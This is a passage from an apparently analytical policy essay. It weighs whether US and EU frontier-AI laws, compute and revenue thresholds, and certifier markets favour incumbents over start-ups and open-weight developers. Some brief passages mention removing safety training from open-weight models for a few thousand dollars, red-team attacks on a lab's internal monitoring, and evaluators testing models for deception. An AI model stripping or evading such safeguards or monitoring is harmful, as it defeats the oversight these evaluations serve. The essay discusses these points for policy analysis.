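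That exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are public. The FRONTIER Act limits its cybersecurity duty to nonpublic weights, but this Act does not, so a large developer of open-weight models has to work out what it could mean to secure weights that anyone can download.

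The EU places a lighter burden on firms that fine-tune. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The start-up in the example would use far less. The AI Act imposes these duties without offering legal protection in return, so it is a mandate rather than a bargain, but an American bargain could borrow both rules.

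### American firms that use Chinese models

Customers who left an American open developer would not necessarily go to OpenAI or Anthropic. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and that they are close behind the best closed models in some fields. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

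On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a report on American firms' reliance on these models. They reported that start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, customizable and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that American developers offered no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. They also warned that a model's use is hard to track because it can be downloaded once, renamed and built into other products.

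IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told the investigators it ran customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models helped it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers or had a commercial agreement with them.

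American certifiers would therefore have little leverage over Alibaba. It has no contract with Airbnb that could require a certificate, and it is probably harder to sue in an American court than a company based in California. An American open developer would face the lawsuits without being able to qualify for protection from them. A bargain whose conditions open developers could not meet might thus help Chinese open developers as well as American closed ones.

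Closed incumbents would benefit more if the government also restricted Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen also called for an American open-weight initiative. If Congress adopted the restrictions without the initiative, and federal agencies insisted on certificates, the remaining suppliers could be mostly closed developers.

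### Open release removes safeguards that certification would test

Defenders of certification can answer that open developers are asking for credit for safeguards they cannot keep in place. An inspector who examines a closed model also examines the filters that block dangerous requests, the monitoring, and the developer's power to close accounts. Published weights come without any of these protections. The model may still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that training. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing the safeguards from a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing. The US standards institute NIST had identified that model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

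Suppose two developers have identical models that can write working cyberattacks. The closed developer's safeguards block 99.9% of attempts, and the inspector judges that acceptable. The open developer's safeguards would block the same share on the day of release, but almost none after someone removed them. If the inspector applies the same standard for acceptable harm to both, only the closed model passes. To certify both, the inspector would have to tolerate more harm from the open model or assume that nobody would tamper with it.

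This answer is convincing for dangerous models, but it does not justify failing a model that could do little harm even with every safeguard removed. A certifier that required all developers to monitor usage would fail such a model with no benefit to safety. The open developers' objection is therefore strong against a checklist of controls but much weaker against a test of likely harm. The FRONTIER Act is closer to a test of harm, because its standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) also recommends regulating capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone.

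Open developers also dispute how much harm open models do. NVIDIA and the other signatories argue that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They could add that releasing an American model does little extra damage if a Chinese model already offers the same help. The FRONTIER Act probably leaves limited room for this argument, because it excludes risks from already public information only if a substantially similar version is available from something other than a foundation model.

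In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a defense took years. But it denied ever advocating a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and praised proposals that exempt less capable ones entirely. It argued that whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". It also pointed to research on new training methods that might make open weights safer.

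Amodei said in August that he favored rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks, according to Kahn. This position is consistent, but such rules may allow fewer open models as models improve. If every frontier model becomes dangerous with its safeguards removed, every open frontier model would fail a neutral test, and open developers could release only weaker ones. Critics also note that Anthropic would lose nothing directly. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the company had released no open-weight models by then and still had not signed the industry letter after OpenAI and Google belatedly did.

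### A safe harbor built for open weights

One way around the problem is to exempt open models. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House exempted American open models from its voluntary review of frontier models. In a bargain that trades legal protection for oversight, though, developers exempt from the oversight would normally not get the protection either.

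Legislators could instead excuse developers from requirements they cannot meet. California's SB 1000, a bill on disclosures in AI-generated content, would require compliance only as far as "technically feasible". The Build, a blog, observes that someone with a model's weights could remove its watermarking step in an afternoon. The same clause in a certification scheme would let open developers qualify, but they would receive full protection for meeting fewer conditions than their closed rivals.

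Leading AI labs want Congress to shield them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats such as model theft and distillation, the training of a smaller model to copy a more sophisticated one. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute issue brief from October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose granting that safe harbor to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

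Evaluating a model before release avoids most of the impossible conditions. The lab does not have to monitor strangers or recall files to qualify, and a model too dangerous to publish would stay closed. Regular releases would also let American customers plan around them, which the authors say is impossible now because releases are voluntary and irregular. The authors expect competition among companies hosting the published models to push prices toward the cost of computing.

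The safe harbor would protect only the cooperation between labs. A lab would still face tort claims if a published model injured someone, and so would a start-up that fine-tuned it. The schedule could also be hard to enforce, because a lab that wanted to keep its models closed would have little reason to help them pass the evaluation.

Not every small firm would gain, either. Start-ups that build applications would get cheaper models, but a small developer that sells its own open models would have to compete with free ones from the largest labs. Joint action against distillation, which the signatories of the July letter describe as a widely used and often legitimate way to improve a model, could also hurt that developer. The safe harbor would let the labs take such action without the usual fear of an antitrust suit.

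## The reply that thresholds and tiers spare smaller developers

Legislators can exempt small firms from a fixed cost. Defenders of AI oversight point out that the main American proposals already do this, because their expensive duties apply only to developers above some level of revenue, spending or training compute.

Dario Amodei made this case in August 2026, in a public reply to the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the frontier companies, itself included, and give smaller rivals an advantage. One of his examples was SB 53, a California law on frontier models that Anthropic supported. He said it completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that the government testing Anthropic favors would be stricter for frontier models than for those behind them. He also said that Anthropic's preferred way of pacing AI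 development would hold back the very best models but not the firms catching up.

If he is right, such rules impose a cost on the dominant firms that their smaller rivals escape, which is the reverse of what Salop and Scheffman described. That cost would not be a barrier to entry under either Bain's or Stigler's definition.

Amodei overstates SB 53's exemption, though. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer of any size that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These duties are light for a developer with revenue below $500 million, whose report covers such things as the release date, languages and intended uses, but not risk testing. The expensive duties do begin at that threshold,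 in keeping with the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

### The thresholds compared

New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds as California. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, and it takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three laws a de facto national standard because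 developers offer the same models in those states as everywhere else.

The European Union sets lower compute thresholds and has no revenue test, according to CSIS's comparison, *Toward a Federal Framework*. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal regime that combines a compute threshold with either of two financial thresholds. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act put its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, has three tiers.

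| Rule or proposal | Line for any duty | Line for heavier duties | Lighter duties | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Short report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Same as California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs |
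| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Same as New York | Same as California, plus registration, a fee and a yearly outside audit |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation by the European AI Office | Technical documentation; copyright policy | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 operations, plus over $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | None | None | Safety framework, risk reports every six months, independent evaluator, security program |
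| Great American AI Act draft | Any frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Safety framework; assessment by a licensed IVO |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; top tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | Safety framework and yearly audit; in the top tier, also a licensed IVO |

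The European thresholds protect start-ups the least, because even a company with no revenue faces the heaviest duties once it trains a model with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. Anthropic's own framework uses the same compute threshold but exempts developers that stay under both of its financial thresholds, so it fits Amodei's description better than SB 53 does.

New York moved toward sparing start-ups as it revised its bill. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the RAISE Act applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing. A well-funded start-up can spend that much before it earns anything. The final amendment defined large developers by revenue instead and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The attorney general can seek those penalties only from large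 developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, so a smaller company that neglected its lighter duties would not face them.

The same text requires large developers to pay for the new state office in "pro rata shares" but does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If every large developer paid the same amount, a company that had just passed $500 million in revenue would owe as much as one with $65 billion.

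### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The bottom tier consists of frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

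A developer counts as "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has done so. It must also register with the Commerce Department, pay a fee, and send the department a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

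"Very large" developers have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They have all the duties of the lower tiers and must also retain a licensed IVO. The IVO judges whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, and reports to the government at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to answer each report in writing, and the government can demand extra assessments at any time.

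Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill partly because of this structure. He compares the two kinds of inspection to grading an essay, where a professor can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question but has to work to judge the argument. For the middle tier, the auditor makes only the easier check, whether a company followed its own framework. The bill reserves the more laborious inspection for firms with billions in revenue.

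Compared with the earlier draft, the FRONTIER Act helps some mid-sized developers and burdens others. The draft would have required a licensed IVO for every frontier developer above $500 million in revenue. Under the bill, a company that earned $600 million a year and spent $3 billion over three years would need only the compliance audit. But the bill's spending threshold of $50 million over three years is less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the state figure. The bill would therefore cover a start-up with heavy spending and modest sales, which the draft exempted from outside inspection.

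### Who gets the relief

In return for this oversight, the bill would preempt state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. King describes this as affecting new state laws. The sponsors evidently intend it to cover existing laws too, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets.

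The bill would not protect developers from tort claims. It preserves generally applicable state law, so someone injured by a model could still sue its developer, however well the developer had done in its audits. Only the IVOs would get immunity from lawsuits. They would not be liable for catastrophic harm from models they had assessed unless their own willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The Great American AI Act draft also preserved common law claims. Its preemption was broader, covering every state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but it would have expired after three years.

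This kind of preemption especially suits small firms. The clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever their size, so a company too small to have any federal duties would still be free of state ones. For example, Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require outside audits of developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models over a year, according to CSIS. The FRONTIER Act would stop Michigan from enforcing that requirement, and a developer of that size would have no federal duties either unless it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

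The critics' theory fits this case poorly. Stigler argued that an industry would prefer a benefit that newcomers could not share, but every newcomer gets this legal protection without an inspection. The protection may not be worth much to most of them, because current state laws already don't apply to them.

### Four developers under the bill

Suppose each of the first three developers below has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The money figures are totals for the past three years.

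| Developer | FRONTIER Act | Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of billions in revenue, over $10 billion in AI spending | Top tier: yearly audit and licensed IVO | Yearly audit | Covered |
| $60 million in revenue, $2 billion in AI spending | Middle tier: yearly audit | Reports only | Covered if it spends over $1 billion in one year |
| No revenue, $12 billion in AI spending | Bottom tier: reports only | Reports only | Covered |
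| No model above 10^26 operations | No duties | No duties | Covered if above 10^25 and past a money line |

The company with tens of billions in revenue bears the most under every proposal, as Amodei says it should.

The fixed-cost argument is most convincing for in-between firms like the start-up with $60 million in revenue. It exceeds the revenue threshold by $10 million, so it must hire an auditor. At the $10 million a year used in earlier examples, the audit would cost a sixth of its annual revenue, though only 1.5% of what it spends on AI. The start-up also gets a poor trade, because preemption relieves it of little more than some short reports to the states and adds a federal audit that Illinois would not have required.

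The lab with no revenue has spent six times as much as that start-up but has fewer obligations, because a developer must pass both financial thresholds to enter a higher tier. If the lab used its model only internally, it would not even have to publish a report, since that duty begins when a developer releases a model to outsiders. King's first of two criticisms is that a developer must pass both thresholds. He points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything, and he wants Congress to put a developer in the top tier if it passes either one.

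King's change would move the lab from the bottom tier to the top without affecting small firms, since few of them have $5 billion in revenue or $10 billion to spend. Congress would need to be more careful with the middle tier. If meeting either threshold were enough there, any company that had trained a big enough model and had $50 million in revenue over three years would face an audit, even if its budget were small. The present gap is a drawback for safety, but it hardly entrenches incumbents, because it treats a heavily funded newcomer more lightly than the companies that newcomer hopes to overtake.

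King says that companies with no frontier model, which he calls the vast majority of the AI industry, would have no duties. That is true of the fourth developer, although a firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model might have to count the original training.

The tiers do not exempt small frontier developers from the bill's strongest sanctions. Unlike New York's penalties, the federal fines of up to $1 million a day apply to the bottom tier. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier model that appeared to present an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it until a final order was issued. A large developer could keep selling its other models during that time, but a start-up with only one model would have nothing to sell. Such orders should be rare because the risk must be so grave.

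### What a fixed compute line catches over time

The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. The falling cost of training has two opposite effects on what the figure covers.

As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. If a training run of that size really cost $100 million and the price fell 30% a year, the same run would cost about $17 million after five years. Ball objected to fixed model thresholds for this reason.

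Better training methods have the opposite effect. Suppose a model takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today, and researchers halve the computing required for a given level of ability every year. In two years, someone could train an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, which is no longer above the line. If the first model was dangerous enough to need oversight, the second presumably is too, but its developer would have no duties.

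King's second criticism concerns this problem. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. The version before the U.S. House of Representatives requires a review every two years that takes account of advances in efficiency, even though such advances would often be a reason to lower the compute threshold. King would let the Under Secretary move the compute threshold in either direction. He thinks it would be even better if a model could also count as a frontier model by scoring high enough on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department.

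The ban on lowering thresholds is valuable to small developers because it stops officials from extending the rules to them. A benchmark test would take away some of that security, because it would cover a start-up that matched the leading models with a tenth of their computing. Such a start-up might be the most serious threat the incumbents face.

The harm would be limited, though, because the bill keeps its compute threshold separate from its financial thresholds. A start-up that King's change brought into the bottom tier would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents, but it would not need an audit until it had also spent $1 billion and earned more than $50 million. Congress could therefore fix the safety problem without burdening small firms much, if it left the financial thresholds unchanged.

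Smaller developers might not stay exempt. Legislators exempt them largely because they believe that only the biggest models can do catastrophic harm, but California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous enough to need further legislation. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, which was that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. Anthropic also expects that dangerous models may take less computing to train, and suggests eventually basing the threshold on capabilities.

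From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the question of which companies the law should cover as one of the choices still open to the state.

Nobody outside the companies can be sure which models are above the compute threshold today. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations, all from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. Either Anthropic and Google, two of the leading developers, fell outside the American thresholds or, more likely, the estimates missed some models. SB 53 directs the department to favor definitions that outsiders can verify, and revenue is probably easier to check than training compute.

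### Reaching the spending line

A challenger may still cross the spending and revenue thresholds as computing gets cheaper, because matching the best models requires keeping up with what the leaders spend. A single training run at the $1 billion that *Certified Safe* projected for 2027 would bring a developer to the middle tier's spending threshold, and $50 million in revenue over three years is a modest target for a company with that much invested. If spending at the frontier keeps rising, the middle tier will eventually include almost every start-up that could realistically compete with the incumbents.

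The Under Secretary could prevent this by raising the spending threshold, but the bill does not require it. The bill also does not automatically adjust its dollar figures for inflation, whereas Anthropic's framework does so for its revenue threshold.

A start-up just below a threshold also has a reason to stay there. One that has spent $2 billion and earned $49.9 million over the past three years would enter the middle tier if it signed a new contract worth $200,000. If the framework, the audit and registration together cost $10 million a year, the contract would lose money unless much more business followed, so the start-up might postpone the sale. A company with a cheaper model might end its training run just short of 10^26 operations. Economists call it bunching when firms gather just under a threshold to avoid the obligations above it.

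The founders might also sell to a large developer that already has an auditor and could absorb the business cheaply. A threshold meant to protect independent start-ups could therefore make independence less attractive just as they began to grow.

How much this matters depends on how fast the start-up is growing. Investors who have put $2 billion into a company expect far more than $50 million in sales, and would not want it to turn customers away to avoid an audit. The threshold is more likely to deter a slow-growing company, or one that can serve its customers well enough with a smaller model.

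The bill also gives latecomers less time to prepare. Companies that already qualify as large when it becomes law would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. A start-up that qualified three years later would have 90 days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar rule for audits, giving existing large developers almost 18 months from the governor's signature and later ones 90 days. This difference fits Stigler's definition, a cost that entrants bear and incumbents did not. The disadvantage is mild, since a start-up can see its revenue and spending approaching the thresholds, and legislators could remove it by giving every developer a year.

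Amodei's other examples have a similar limit. Stricter tests for frontier models help a challenger while it is behind. Once it catches up, it faces the same tests as the incumbents, but with less experience passing them.

### When the threshold limits the protection

Amodei's reply works best for rules that offer no protection from lawsuits. Under Anthropic's framework, for example, compliance would not bring immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability, and preemption would be narrow and come only in exchange for a rigorous federal regime. A small developer that falls outside such a regime avoids the cost of compliance and gives up no legal advantage.

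Exemption helps smaller developers less when the bargain is over tort liability. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. But the bill defines a developer as someone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Anyone below both thresholds would not have to meet the conditions and would not get the bill's protection from liability.

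Suppose two companies' models each contribute to a disaster, and both companies were careless but not reckless. The company that spent $150 million on computing could have the claims against it dismissed, while the one that spent $50 million would have to defend itself in court. Supporters of the threshold can answer that cheaper models are unlikely to cause harm on that scale, so the smaller company loses little. That may be true today, but the argument weakens as dangerous models take less computing to build.

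Legislators could let developers below the threshold opt in. A smaller company could then meet the conditions and receive the same protection, but it would have to bear the compliance costs that the threshold was meant to spare it.

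## The reply that certification can lower costs for new entrants

Some defenders of certification think many small developers would opt in despite the fee, because operating without it is already expensive. They argue that critics wrongly compare the bargain with a world in which a start-up has no legal costs. In practice, a start-up can face ruinous lawsuits, differing state laws, and customers who cannot tell whether its model is safe. A certificate that eased those burdens might save it more than the fee.

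### Costs that entrants already bear

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 bills to regulate AI by mid-2025. Most bills never pass, but a start-up that sells nationwide must track those that do. Hadfield also mentions wrongful-death suits that blame chatbot companies for young people's suicides.

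In the earlier example, lawsuits cost 1% of revenue, or $500,000 a year for a start-up with $50 million in sales. In practice the cost would vary from year to year. If the start-up had a one-in-sixteen chance each year of a lawsuit that cost it $8 million, the average would still be $500,000, but a single suit would exceed its annual profit of $7 million. An incumbent would face more suits but could absorb each of them. Defending a lawsuit is therefore partly a fixed cost too, but the critics usually count only the fixed cost of complying.

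Customers also have trouble judging a new developer. Researchers can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it, but Hadfield points out that they cannot do this with the most advanced models, which companies protect as trade secrets. A hospital choosing a model therefore has to rely on the developer's reputation, which a start-up doesn't have.

### What a certificate could be worth

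Strong legal protection could end a weak lawsuit before discovery, the expensive stage in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The FRONTIER Act shows how this might work, although it protects verifiers (IVOs) rather than developers. Under the version before the U.S. House of Representatives, someone who sues an IVO over a catastrophe must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Discovery cannot begin until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

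The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supports the bill's original affirmative defense for similar reasons, arguing that it would add predictability and discourage frivolous suits. The weaker presumption that replaced it would have saved developers less.

Suppose the start-up would pay $1 million a year to remove its legal risk, twice what that risk costs it on average, because one bad year could ruin it. Cheaper insurance might give it some of the same benefit. An insurer with few past claims to go on may charge extra for the uncertainty, and a certifier's report would help it tell careful developers from careless ones. This is a prediction, since California's scheme has not yet certified anyone.

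Credibility could be worth more. Suppose a hospital puts the chance of a serious failure at 2% for a well-known developer's model and 10% for the start-up's, and a failure would cost the hospital $5 million. The start-up then has to charge $400,000 less to win the contract. If a trusted certificate lowered the hospital's estimate for the start-up's model to 3%, the discount would shrink to $50,000. With ten such customers, the start-up would gain $3.5 million a year. The incumbent would gain less from each customer, because customers already trust it.

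On these figures, a certificate is worth $4.5 million a year to the start-up. The start-up would still turn down the $10 million certificate in the earlier examples, but it would buy one that cost $4 million. The defenders' argument therefore depends heavily on the price of a certificate.

The reply also depends on start-ups remaining free to decline certification. The Reason Foundation supported SB 813 but warned against giving certifiers coercive power when certification is meant to be voluntary. It gave the example of FINRA, a private body that grew out of voluntary associations and now plays a central part in regulating American stockbrokers.

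A certificate helps less with differing state laws. If each state ran its own scheme, a start-up could face several inspections instead of several statutes. Uniformity comes from preemption, and Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praises the bill for replacing a patchwork of fifty states with uniform standards, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But the bill would leave states free to regulate how businesses use and deploy AI, to protect minors, and to set conditions for their own purchases, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A start-up that trains frontier models would have fewer rules to follow, but one that sells hiring software would probably notice little change, because laws on hiring tools mostly concern their use.

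### Relief without a certificate

Legislators could give everyone shorter lawsuits and uniform rules without requiring a certificate. Lyons (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for something close to this in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*. He says special liability rules for AI favor large companies, which can afford testing, audits, bigger legal teams and more insurance when start-ups, nonprofits and smaller firms generally can't.

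Lyons's main example is the Colorado AI Act, which he describes as requiring organizations to avoid algorithmic discrimination when they use AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. An organization that met all the law's requirements would get only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. SB 813 offered the same kind of relief in May 2025, but organizations could not opt out of Colorado's duties. Lyons would rather apply the ordinary law of discrimination, fraud and negligence to everyone, whether a person or a machine caused the harm.

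This is a good argument for exempting small firms from AI-specific statutes. It does not support shielding firms from ordinary negligence claims, which Lyons wants to keep. He does not discuss whether relief should depend on certification, and his reasons could support either answer. He says small firms cannot afford costs such as testing and auditing, so a compulsory certificate might recreate the problem. But he also worries about the costs of litigation and insurance, which a certificate that carried legal protection could reduce.

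A start-up that mainly fears lawsuits would benefit most from unconditional legal protection. That protection wouldn't help a start-up whose main problem is winning customers, because a hospital considering its model would know no more about it than before. This start-up would need the inspection, and might pay for one even without legal protection.

### How competition among certifiers could lower the price

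The theory of regulatory markets is the most developed account of how oversight might become cheaper. Clark and Hadfield (2020) set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, and Hadfield and Clark (2026) expanded it in *Regulatory Markets*. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when the first paper appeared and now works at Anthropic, and such a market would regulate both companies.

In their scheme, the government sets the outcome that regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leaves the methods to private regulators. It licenses several regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome. Every company covered by the law must hire one of them, but can choose which and can switch. Because all the regulators must reach the same outcome to keep their licenses, they are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency. In its basic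 form, the scheme is mandatory. Ball's framework turns the same kind of market into a bargain by making participation optional and adding legal protection.

Competition could lower costs by giving certifiers a reason to invest in better tools, which they could then use for many clients. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to build software that monitors AI systems automatically, and to take over some of the red-teaming (simulated attacks) that developers now do themselves. They note that this technology is expensive to develop.

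Suppose that $8 million of the $10 million certificate pays for building tests and $2 million for running them on one developer's models. The price then depends on how many clients share the tests:

| Market of 20 developers | Clients per certifier | Cost per client |
|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 20 | $2.4 million |
| Five certifiers | 4 | $4 million |
| Ten certifiers | 2 | $6 million |

A single certifier would have the lowest costs but little reason to pass the savings on. Competition among five would probably force them to charge close to $4 million, and the start-up in the example would buy certification at that price. With ten, each certifier would have too few clients to spread the cost of the tests, and the start-up would decline. The theory therefore holds only if there are enough certifiers to compete and enough developers to support them all, including small developers if there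 are few frontier companies.

Clark and Hadfield recognize this limit. They write that a competitive market of regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a certain type of AI. They suggest capping each regulator's share of the market and making it easier for companies to switch, with rules on sharing data and moving it between regulators. Ease of switching affects price because a certifier can charge more when a client can't easily leave. If a start-up would have to spend $1 million explaining its systems to a new certifier, its current one can overcharge it by nearly that much.

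A certifier could also find more clients by working in several jurisdictions. Hadfield and Clark imagine private regulators that check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. One of them holds licenses from Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, so a company that hires it can sell in all three, though each country still sets its own targets. American states could also license the same certifiers, which would spare a start-up some duplicate inspections without federal preemption.

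A choice of certifiers might also help small firms. Hadfield and Clark observe that large corporations can more easily pay employees to sit full-time on the committees that write industry standards. Under the theory, a start-up with unusual technology could look for a regulator whose methods suit it instead of adapting to procedures its biggest competitors helped write. King praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers and leaving detailed technical standards out of the law. Fathom, which says it takes no money from corporations, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that can keep improving their methods.

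### Whether cheap certification would be any good

All of this assumes that a regulator cannot win business by being lenient. That is reasonable for self-driving cars, because a government can count the crashes among each regulator's clients, but catastrophes caused by AI are too rare for a government to compare regulators this way. For the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark propose that a group of experts judge whether each regulator's testing justifies "high confidence" that the model is safe from such misuse. The government would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but it would judge their methods rather than their results.

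*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how private regulation of AI could fail. In the model, a private regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies see its choice before deciding how safely to behave. Good tests can cost more than the companies' fees bring in, so without government help every regulator chooses poor ones. If the government pays all regulators the same amount, they still choose poor tests because those remain more profitable.

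Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch undermines itself. Companies that know their regulator is good will behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behavior that they should have detected.

Such payments could improve the tests without raising a start-up's fee, because the government would pay. The FRONTIER Act relies instead on the threat of revoking a license. Its immunity for IVOs may hold fees down, because a verifier that nobody can sue needs less insurance, but it also removes a reason to be careful. Hadfield and Clark treat the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning, since the law shielded them from liability for mistaken ratings and no government body formally oversaw them. A licensing authority would at least oversee IVOs.

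Poor tests would also make certification useless to an honest start-up. If careless developers could buy the same certificate, the hospital would learn nothing from it, and the $3.5 million benefit would disappear.

### Who gets the evaluators now

The current supply of evaluators is a rough test of the theory, and so far most of their visible work has been for the largest developers. In February and March 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems to find weaknesses.

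Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic has also pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to do the same.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That amounts to two years of one expert's time for a single client. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks on site examining OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.

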